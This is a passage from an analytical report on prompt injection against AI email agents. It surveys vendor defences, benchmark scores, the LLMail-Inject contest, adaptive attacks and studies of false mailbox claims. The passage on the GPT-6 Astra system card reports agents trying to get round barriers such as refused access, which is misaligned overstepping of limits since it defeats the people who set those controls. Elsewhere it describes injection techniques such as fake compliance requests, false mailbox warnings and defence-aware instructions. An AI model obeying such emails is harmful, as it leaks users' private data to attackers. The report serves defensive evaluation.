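OpenClaw's users can restrict its tools, but only the company that made the model reading their mail can retrain it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to resist injections. They also sell their own agents. ChatGPT, for example, can research a user's emails, and Google has built Gemini into Gmail. All three publish accounts of their defences and scores from their tests. They have a commercial interest in what they publish, but they also see attacks and results that outsiders don't.

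### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI's March 2026 article *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* explains the reasoning behind the company's defences. Early attacks could be as simple as a command placed in a Wikipedia article, which models often followed because their training had included nothing similar. Newer models rarely follow such commands. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which someone uses a plausible story to get another person to do something.

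OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It lists several routine office tasks, including sending an employee's name and address to an outside system described as an approved compliance service. The email also says that the reader's assistant already has permission to send them. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might concern a new employee.

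That rate applies to one email and one request, and OpenAI does not give the number of trials. The request also helped the attacker because it matched the email's subject and encouraged the agent to follow up on whatever it found, though an office worker might well ask for the same thing. OpenAI responds with general controls on outgoing data and mentions no fix specific to this attack.

A common recommendation is to place an injection classifier, or "AI firewall", between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Microsoft's classifier also missed the EchoLeak email, whose instructions read like ordinary office requests.

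OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee or threaten her, and no training will teach her to spot every lie, so the company's software limits the refunds she can give and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist deception better than a person, but says such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

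### What happens before data leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An agent that reads mail cannot do without the source, so most of OpenAI's controls apply to the sinks. When an email tries to make ChatGPT send private information to an attacker, the defences work in this order:

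1. The model may refuse because of its training. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail at this point.
2. If the email persuades the model, the agent tries to open a web address that contains the information. A mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the request would give a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation.
3. If it would, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to continue.

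OpenAI applies the same mechanism to pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that the restructuring email attacked. The agent can also create and use small applications inside ChatGPT. These run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

Safe Url checks what information a request would reveal, which suits mail agents better than checking who owns the destination, as Microsoft's and Salesforce's allowlists did. The lapsed domain in ForcedLeak and the Bing service in SearchLeak were both on approved lists, but the requests to them contained private data, which a check on content could have caught. Such a check might still miss data that an attacker has told the agent to encode or paraphrase, and OpenAI's article gives no detection rate for data disguised in either way.

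Blocking a request also leaves the agent running, and it may still be acting on the attacker's story and try another way to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, describes a test that gave agents office tasks and put barriers in their way, such as a refusal of access. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The test mainly involved low stakes and left out the outer controls that might have stopped such attempts. Still, the rates suggest that a block on one way out needs matching blocks on the others, because the agent may try those next.

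### When the model decides whether to ask

OpenAI gives the agent a confirmation policy for actions such as sending a message or making a purchase. The policy lists cases in which the agent must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI trains Astra to follow the policy, but the policy is part of the agent's instructions, so the model has to recognise that a case applies. Copilot in Outlook, by contrast, cannot send its draft until the user presses a button.

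OpenAI tested the policy in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software. The tasks contained traps, such as ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the share of runs with a harmful unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's share was already much lower without the policy, at 3.4%, and fell only slightly with it, to 3.0%. Its data exfiltration rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

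OpenAI describes these as tests of an agent's care with difficult tasks, not of injections. It made the tasks harder than ordinary work, so the rates do not predict how often Astra would leak a real company's data. They do suggest a limit to the policy, because Astra may have leaked the remaining data without recognising that it was disclosing anything, and so had no reason to ask. A successful injection has much the same effect, since it leads the model to treat the action in the email as authorised. A company that wants to approve every outgoing message therefore needs code that holds each one until someone approves it.

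### How Google turns an attack into a defence

The security company HiddenLayer reported that Gemini in Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, was susceptible to indirect prompt injection (SC Media, *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google now handles such reports. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know it, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to a team. Google's catalogue of attacks also includes those found by its own testers, automated attackers and outsiders it pays for reports.

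Google can respond most quickly by changing its deterministic defences, which it can do without retraining a model. A central policy engine holds the rules for confirming actions, cleaning up web addresses and using tools in sequence. A rule about sequence could, for instance, stop an agent from sending a message after it has read an email from outside the company. Google can also block a known attack by its wording. This gains time but is easy to get round, for the reason David C gives against filters based on phrases.

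Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variants of the attack. It trains its classifiers on some variants and tests them on others, and engineers also revise the prompts of defences that use language models. Finally, Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence on and with it off. This is the right way to measure what a defence adds, because nothing else changes. But Gavish doesn't publish the success rates, so nobody outside Google can tell which defence stops the most attacks.

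### Training against injections

OpenAI and Google both train their models on attacks that other models generate. OpenAI's attacking model is called GPT-Red, and the company trained it through self-play, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains. In outline, this kind of training has four steps:

1. The attacking model writes an injection and places it in material that an agent will read during an ordinary task.
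2. The agent attempts the task, and a grader checks whether it obeyed the injection.
3. The attacking model receives a reward if the injection worked, so over many rounds it learns to write better ones.
4. The agent's model trains on these attacks and receives a reward for completing the user's task without obeying them.

The last step has to reward the model for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the injection. A model could defeat every injection by ignoring all requests in emails, but it would then be useless to someone who asks it to deal with a colleague's emailed list of changes. OpenAI uses a similar loop for its browser agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI's automated attackers learn to plan injections that unfold over long, multi-step tasks, as the BrokenClaw emails did. OpenAI also uses records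 of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

The training helps. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold reduction. But those attacks came from the same programme that supplied attacks for the training. On attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The difference in how the two tests count attempts explains little of the gap. Astra seems to have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general, as one would expect if training covers some kinds of injection more thoroughly than others.

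OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such attacker in its section on prompt injection.

Training made Google's Gemini models more resistant to an adaptive attack in a test using an email agent. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family up to then. In the test, an automated attacker repeatedly generated injections, discarded those that failed and refined the promising ones. It succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Both models are now old, but the test is one of the few published by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that used email as the setting.

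### What the latest scores measure

The companies now report much lower rates, from tests that differ in almost every respect. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use, in which an agent operates a graphical interface. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody revised them in response to Astra. OpenAI's safeguards were on during the test.

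Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero for the browser agent.

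Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which does not describe the test. Google published a safety report of more than 200 pages for the model. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's resistance to injections "world class" but complains that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

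In the table, a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks | Safeguards | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Injections in third-party content | Average per attempt | Generated by GPT-Red | – | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use (Gray Swan) | Within 15 | Fixed set of 1,810 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
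| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / within 15 | – | – | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | – | – | – | 0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Web pages, code and email | – | – | – | 0.7% | Punto Informatico |

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models. Anthropic reports a rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 27.0%. Both companies used Gray Swan and counted 15 attempts, so the difference must come from the attacks, the set-up or the version of the model. It is large enough to change the order of two models with similar scores.

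Safeguards can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, when Opus 4.8 reasoned at length before acting, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and this reasoning off, no attacks succeeded across 129 test environments, apparently the same set in which Opus 5 later had the same result. A developer who builds a mail agent directly on Anthropic's model may not have those safeguards, in which case the low rates would not apply. Even if no attacks succeed in 129 scenarios, they could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones.

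The way an agent reaches the mailbox may matter too. VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent can read mail by operating a webmail page on screen or by calling a tool that returns the text. The tool looks safer, although these tests did not compare the two for email.

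Some companies will choose a smaller model to save money on repetitive work such as sorting mail. In October, Anthropic released one such model, Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, mostly without the production safeguards. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was again in graphical computer use. These results partly answer Irarrázaval's worry that smaller models would be easier to attack, because the gap has narrowed on some tests, though it has not closed.

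None of the current scores in the table is for a mailbox alone. OpenAI used to publish a test of injections through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, but dropped it because recent models had reached the top of the scale, where the test can't distinguish between them. The connector test for GPT-5.5 also used attacks that OpenAI already knew, as VentureBeat pointed out, so its results are little evidence of how the model handles new ones.

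### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an older model that can be compared with this formula. In a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. For ten attempts, the formula gives

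*P*₁₀ = 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%.

The measured rate was 33.6%. For 100 attempts the formula gives 99%, but the measured rate was only 63%.

The formula overestimates because, as in the hackmyclaw challenge, the attempts were not independent. Some scenarios were breached early, while no attack in the set worked on others, so further attempts on those added nothing. An attacker's chance of success still rose from one in 21 with a single attempt to nearly two in three with a hundred. The rate for Opus 5 started much lower and rose tenfold between one attempt and 15.

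A company cannot tell from such an average whether its own agent resembles the scenarios that were easy to attack or the hard ones. If it resembles the easy ones, an attacker may succeed by the second or third email. The benchmark's attacks may also be better than those most inboxes receive. All 6,000 emails sent to Irarrázaval's assistant failed, although its model, Opus 4.6, had shown clear weaknesses in Anthropic's own tests. The published rates are most useful to a company as a warning about capable, persistent attackers, and TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's rates do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

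### Progress on a problem the companies call unsolved

OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model against prompt injection, and Google describes Argon as its most resilient yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software.

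They have also said the problem remains. After researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could redirect OpenAI's browser agent, the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Gavish writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". When Anthropic had reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate to 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described this as still a meaningful risk.

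These statements are compatible, because the claims of progress compare a model with its predecessors, while the warnings concern what an attacker can still do. Attack success rates have fallen too much since 2025, and too consistently across companies, to dismiss the progress as marketing. But a lower rate does not limit the damage from a successful attack. If a single injection works, an agent that can forward any email in a mailbox can still forward all of them.

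OpenAI defends its position by comparing injection to scams and social engineering, which society has also never eliminated. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading, and it is inaccurate in one respect. An email that works on one agent has a good chance of working on others with the same model and a similar set-up, whereas a story that fools one employee may fail on the next because people differ. The harm a new attack does therefore depends partly on whether other attackers learn of it before the provider does, since the provider can correct every copy of the model at once.

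For now, OpenAI asks users to reduce the risk themselves by checking confirmation requests carefully, letting the agent browse while logged out where possible, and avoiding broad instructions such as telling it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. This advice is sensible for one person with one task, but a company that automates a support inbox can hardly avoid broad instructions, because it wants the agent to handle whatever arrives.

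## Two large tests of defences for email agents

The scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rarely show how much protection each defence adds. Two groups of researchers have compared defences for email agents on a large scale. Microsoft ran a public contest called LLMail-Inject, in which hundreds of people tried to redirect a simulated email assistant. Wu and colleagues tested one new form of attack against eleven defences and then against 63 existing applications.

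### A contest with a simulated assistant

The LLMail-Inject competition ran in two phases, from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) that 839 people submitted 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct. Microsoft employees were among the organisers, and several prizewinning attackers co-wrote the paper.

Each contestant wrote the subject and body of an email, which the contest software added to a set of invented office emails. A simulated user then asked the assistant a fixed question. At the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. At the other two, the user asked about a project or a budget, and a search function chose the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker also had to write something the search would select, as in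 EchoLeak.

An email counted as a success only if it got through the whole sequence:

1. The assistant's software retrieved the email and passed it to the model.
2. The defence did not flag it.
3. The model called the tool for sending email, which the user had not asked it to do.
4. The call contained the recipient and text that the organisers had specified. At the fourth level the text included a profit forecast from another email, so the attacker had to steal a figure.

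Contestants knew which defence they faced and could read how it worked, but they never saw the assistant's answer, its system prompt or the exact name of the tool. After each attempt, the website showed them which steps the email had passed. They learned far more than a stranger who emails a company does, but less than the BrokenClaw researcher, who had a private copy of OpenClaw.

The organisers tested four defences, first singly and then all together. Two were spotlighting and the Prompt Shields classifier. Another was an LLM judge, a language model that reads each email and decides whether it contains an injection. The fourth, TaskTracker, compares the numbers a model computes internally before and after it reads the email, rather than examining the wording. A characteristic change in these numbers means the model has probably drifted from the user's task. The first phase had 40 combinations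 to attack, made up of four levels, five defence set-ups and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3.

### Which defences the contestants beat

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 emails succeeded, or less than 1%. The defences account for only part of this low success rate. About 180,000 emails reached the model without a detector flagging them, but the model called the tool for only 7,200 of those, or 4%. It called the tool for 19% of flagged emails. Attackers face a trade-off because wording forceful enough to make the model call the tool is also easier to detect.

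Roughly 24,400 emails made the model send exactly the message the attacker wanted, but detectors flagged about 21,400 of them, or seven in eight.

The share of successful emails is a poor way to compare defences, because a team might send hundreds of variations at one level and then reuse the one that worked elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report a team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a combination that eventually solved it. The table gives this rate for GPT-4o-mini at the fourth level, where the attacker had to steal the forecast. The number of earlier attempts is averaged over all levels and includes only teams that succeeded. The last three columns come from tests after the contest, on emails that had made a model call the tool and on 1,000 genuine emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

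| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Phase 1 attacks flagged | Phase 2 attacks flagged | Genuine emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | – | – | – | 10% |

Microsoft's classifier did worst, and the result is credible because Microsoft employees helped to publish it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the classifier flagged none of the Enron emails. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more attacks but raised some false alarms, as the others did.

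The combined defences worked best against attacks but also flagged the most genuine emails by mistake. If a sales inbox receives 200 genuine emails a day and the software blocks every email that any detector flags, a false-positive rate of 10% would block twenty enquiries a day. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for real use without further adjustment.

Teams needed an average of 506 attempts against the LLM judge, but the standard deviation was 948, so some needed far fewer and others needed thousands.

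### Combining detectors that look at different things

The results allow a check on the idea that several filters catch more than one if their mistakes are unrelated. On the first phase's attacks, Prompt Shields missed 39.6% and TaskTracker with Phi-3 missed 23.9%. If the two made unrelated mistakes, both would miss

0.396 × 0.239 ≈ 9.5%

of the attacks. The measured figure was 11.0%, which is close. A second version of TaskTracker, using a newer model, missed 11.9%. The same calculation predicts that both versions of TaskTracker would miss only 2.8%, but together they missed 7.3%.

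Prompt Shields examines the words of an email, and TaskTracker examines their effect on a model, so one may catch an attack that the other misses. Two versions of TaskTracker check for the same signs and tend to make the same mistakes. Adding a second detector of the same design therefore helps less than one would expect from its score alone.

All the detectors together flagged 99.8% of these attacks, but the LLM judge alone flagged 99.4%. Contestants also wrote many of the emails to beat a single defence. An attacker who knew that a company used two detectors would look for an email that both missed, and the 11% figure is little help in estimating how long that search would take.

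### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's prompt and added prompt rules. They also stripped out special markers that leading teams had used to make part of an email look like a new request from the user. A new blocklist rejected attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them.

Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on, but a screenshot of the leaderboard shows that three teams got past the same defences at the first level with Phi-3 as the model. The choice of model therefore still affected the result, even behind four other layers of defence. The organisers changed so much at once that the contest cannot show which improvement mattered most.

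The attackers improved too. Prompt Shields flagged 60% of the working attacks from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used the same data to measure how much worse detectors do on later attacks. It trained simple text detectors on one part of the data and tested them on another, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. A detector predicting whether an email would trigger the tool scored 0.527 when the phases were mixed, but 0.077 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. A vendor that tests its detector on a random sample of last year's attacks will therefore overestimate how well it catches new ones.

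Hashmi and colleagues also measured false alarms on 339 harmless texts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "cancel". A detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts. After the researchers added similar texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%, and its score on one of the attack collections fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. A company can thus avoid many false alarms if it collects harmless emails that resemble attacks and trains its detector on them.

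Their other recommendation is to check a tool call's details separately from the email's wording. Once the assistant had called the tool, their detector could predict from the text whether the call had the attacker's recipient, with an F1 of 0.939 on the second phase. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 84% of the tool calls in the first phase had that recipient, so a detector that always predicted "yes" would have scored about 0.91 there. The recommendation is still good, since the framework executes the call and can read the actual recipient without predicting it.

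### The old attacks on newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 are now well out of date. In a later version of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails on models not used in the contest, counting any unauthorised tool call as a success. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Those benchmarks reused a small number of attack templates, whereas many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

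The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks, based on twelve techniques it had identified in successful emails. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so the rates measure single attempts with known techniques. A skilled attacker would do better. Still, the fall from 58% to 2% fits the companies' own reports that training helps, although the two figures come from different sets of emails.

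The techniques also work outside email. After the researchers adapted successful emails to other goals, GPT-4o uploaded a file for the attacker in 28% of cases and deleted calendar entries in 45%.

### Attackers who can see how close they came

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers much more feedback than the contest did. Most of their tests on agents used an automated search in which a language model refined its injections, much as Google DeepMind's attacker did against Gemini. Another model scored how close each injection came to working, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. When the defence was a detector, the attacking model also received the detector's confidence score.

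The search usually needed very few of those attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, it found its first working attack after a median of 13 attempts. Spotlighting raised the median only to 14, while PIGuard, the most resistant classifier, raised it to 46. But PIGuard also disrupted ordinary work, reducing the share of the benchmark's tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Attacks succeeded in 47% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, compared with 99% against Gemini. Nasr and colleagues think attacks with a larger budget would have overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

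MELON, one of the defences in the study, tries to detect an injection by its effect on the agent's tool calls. It runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no description of the design. With a description, the rate rose to 95%, because the model could write instructions that took effect only in the first run.

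Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its attack success rate was about 2% with the standard attacks of an agent benchmark, 32% with LLMail-Inject's emails and 96% with the adaptive search. The first figure alone would make the model look nearly immune, although the tests also differed in ways other than the attacks used.

The researchers also ran their own contest, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they beat every challenge. As in LLMail-Inject, the share of successful submissions was misleading. For five of the six models, a larger share succeeded with PromptGuard, another classifier, than without it. The filter is very unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. Participants who had found a working attack probably kept resubmitting shorter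 versions, because the prizes rewarded brevity.

Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem, but nobody in LLMail-Inject's second phase got past the combined defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. Differences in feedback probably explain much of the disagreement, as with the two tests of OpenClaw. LLMail-Inject's contestants learned only which steps an email had passed, while Nasr and colleagues' automated search received a score after every attempt. A company should therefore not expect the combined defences to stop an attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the system. Nasr and colleagues do not publish a separate success rate for combined detectors, so nobody knows how much combining them would slow such an attacker.

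The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before the model reads any untrusted text. Their attack was bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. That is a point in the designs' favour, but the researchers add that such designs suit only some tasks. For example, an agent told to do whatever a customer's email requires cannot finish its plan before reading the email.

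### False claims about the mailbox

Wu and colleagues designed emails that give the agent a false reason to act, whereas most injections just tell it what to do. Each email claims that something is wrong with the mailbox and presents the attacker's action as the repair. An agent that accepts the claim can take that action without abandoning the user's request, because the repair seems necessary before it can continue.

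The researchers tested this with six models and four agent frameworks. The attacker had one of four goals: to steal private mail, send phishing messages to the victim's contacts, give the user a false answer, or clutter or delete mail. The researchers tried five emails for each goal and model in all four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. The attack succeeded in 353 of them, or 73.54%. Older templates, such as a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials, and the best automated method from earlier research succeeded in 33.13%.

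All six models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers removed the false claim and kept the rest of the story, the average rate fell to 23%. When they kept the claim but removed the explanation linking it to the attacker's action, the rate fell to 40%. The false claim therefore accounted for most of the attacks' success, and some models supplied the missing explanation themselves.

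Ordinary mail filters would not have helped much. Four widely downloaded classifiers for spam and phishing flagged between 5% and 9% of the attack emails.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the 480 trials with each defence:

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 353 | 73.54% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the email as untrusted text | 350 | 72.92% |
| General prompt rule | Warns the model not to let emails override the task | 348 | 72.50% |
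| Delimiters | Puts boundaries around the email | 347 | 72.29% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the email | 342 | 71.25% |
| Prompt rule about mailbox claims | Warns against acting on such claims alone | 291 | 60.63% |
| General LLM detector | Looks for injections | 341 | 71.04% |
| BIPIA-style detector | Looks for attempts to override the task | 337 | 70.21% |
| Detector for mailbox claims | Adds a warning to suspicious emails | 334 | 69.58% |
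| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether the agent's reasoning and next action fit the user's goal | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent | Blocks tool calls outside the user's task | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | Checks the claim with the mail server, then checks the action | 0 | 0% |

Spotlighting prevented three attacks out of 353, a difference that chance could easily explain. Marking the email as data does not help here because an assistant is supposed to take facts from data. The harmful part of this attack is a false statement about the mailbox, which a model can treat as true even if it refuses every command in the email.

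The detectors did much worse in this test than in LLMail-Inject, where a language model acting as judge flagged 99% of the working attacks. Both judges had much the same job, but LLMail-Inject's contestants had to make the assistant send a strange message that nobody had requested, while the emails in this test resembled real notices from mail systems. A high detection rate on one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch another kind. When the detector for mailbox claims recognised a dangerous claim, it only put a warning in front of the email and left the agent free to act. The warning did little, but the test doesn't show whether a detector able to block the email would have worked.

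AlignmentCheck and Progent did much better because they check what the agent is about to do. If the user has asked for a summary, Progent can block the agent from sending anything, however convincing the email is. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against Progent, because an action can fit the user's task even when the agent takes it on the basis of a false claim. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy her inbox has authorised it to delete emails, so a false claim in one email could lead it to delete something she needs.

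### Asking the mail server

Suppose two employees receive identical emails warning that their mailbox is full, but one warning is true and an attacker invented the other. A detector that examines only the text will classify both the same way, so it must be wrong about one. A better model or more training examples cannot change this, because the difference between the emails is not in the text.

Wu and colleagues write the agent's belief about the mailbox as *E*ₜ = Φ(*C*ₜ), meaning that the model infers it from everything in its context. The attacker's email is part of that context, so the attacker can influence the belief. Their prototype, EmailStateGuard, instead gets the mailbox's state from the mail server through the user's authenticated connection. It can check whether the mailbox is available, how much of its storage is in use, how many messages it holds and whether a delivery failed.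 An email that falsely claims the mailbox is full does not change what the server reports.

If the server contradicts the claim, the guard blocks the related action. If the server confirms it, the guard then checks whether the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action fit the user's task and are a reasonable response. For example, a full mailbox is no reason to send its contents to an unknown address. This second check matters because a stranger can sometimes make a claim true, for instance by sending enough mail to fill the mailbox.

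The guard stopped all 480 attacks. The researchers calculate that its true failure rate on such attacks is probably no higher than 0.79%, but they note that this treats the trials as independent. The 480 attacks used only 120 different emails, each tried in four frameworks. Counting each email once raises the upper bound to about 3.1%, which would still be far better than any other defence in the table.

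The way the researchers tested the guard is a more serious limit. They built it after designing the attack, and every attack in the test depended on the kind of claim the guard checks. They report no test in which attackers knew about the guard and tried to get round it, and most of the defences studied by Nasr and colleagues failed that kind of test. They also don't report how much legitimate work the guard blocks, which matters because a guard that refused every action would also have stopped all 480 attacks. They don't give separate results for the guard's two checks, so some of the success may come from the limits on tools and recipients, which resemble Progent's.

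The mail server can also confirm only what it records. The restructuring email that OpenAI described said that an outside compliance service was approved to receive employee data, which no mail server could check. To check it, a company would need a list of approved services that outsiders cannot edit. If a message to a sales inbox says that a customer has changed its bank account, an employee could call the number already on file. Someone has to find a trustworthy record for every kind of claim that could lead to a harmful action, and for many claims in ordinary business mail, no such record exists.

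### Sixty-three applications

Wu and colleagues also attacked existing email agents. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and kept the 63 that could connect to a test mailbox and complete the required work. Of these, 50 had both an official website and a history of released versions, which they took as a sign that most were not abandoned demonstrations. The sample still represents openly shared software better than it represents the agents that large companies sell, such as Copilot or Agentforce.

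Each application ran with each of the six models on a Gmail account, which made 378 combinations. The attacker tried to steal a billing email that the researchers had planted among invented messages. An attack counted as a success only if the stolen email arrived in the attacker's mailbox. Attacks succeeded against all 378 combinations, after an average of 1.84 attempts.

The claim that every application fell is less informative than the average, because the researchers counted attempts up to the first success. Anyone who can keep trying will eventually beat an agent that is vulnerable at all. The number of attempts gives a better measure:

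378 successes ÷ 696 attempts ≈ 54% per attempt.

The success rate ranged from about 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Attacks with the same goal succeeded 77% of the time in the controlled trials, so the finished applications were somewhat harder to attack than the agents the researchers built. But at a 54% success rate, an attacker who sends five emails has about a 98% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent.

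A second round used GPT-5.2 with ten email services, including Outlook and Yahoo. Attacks succeeded in 492 combinations after 931 attempts, a success rate of 53% per attempt. Changing the mail provider therefore made little difference, as expected when the weakness is in how the agent interprets a message.

Six of the 63 applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, which should have prevented them from sending the billing email without permission. The researchers still count the attack as successful against all six. They do not say whether someone approved the action or the attack avoided the confirmation step, so the result cannot show whether such steps work.

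The mailboxes contained only invented messages, and the researchers used their own accounts, so no real user lost anything. For the same reason, the test does not show how often the attack would work when the agent reads the attacker's email among many others.

The researchers informed 67 vendors, the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 entries in the public CVE catalogue, yet the flaws were still unrepaired when the paper appeared. Wu and colleagues withheld the entry numbers and the vendors' names to protect users in the meantime, so someone running one of these applications cannot learn from the paper that it is affected.

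## What companies and independent operators report from daily use

Wu and colleagues filled their test mailboxes with invented messages. People who run agents on real enquiries can report which defences they kept after months of use, and a few have published accounts. Most of those who published sell advice or software, and the independent operators publish neither logs nor a count of the attacks they received or stopped. Their accounts are useful evidence of how people build such agents and which defences they gave up on, but not of how safe the agents are.

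### Narrow tools and a sandboxed researcher

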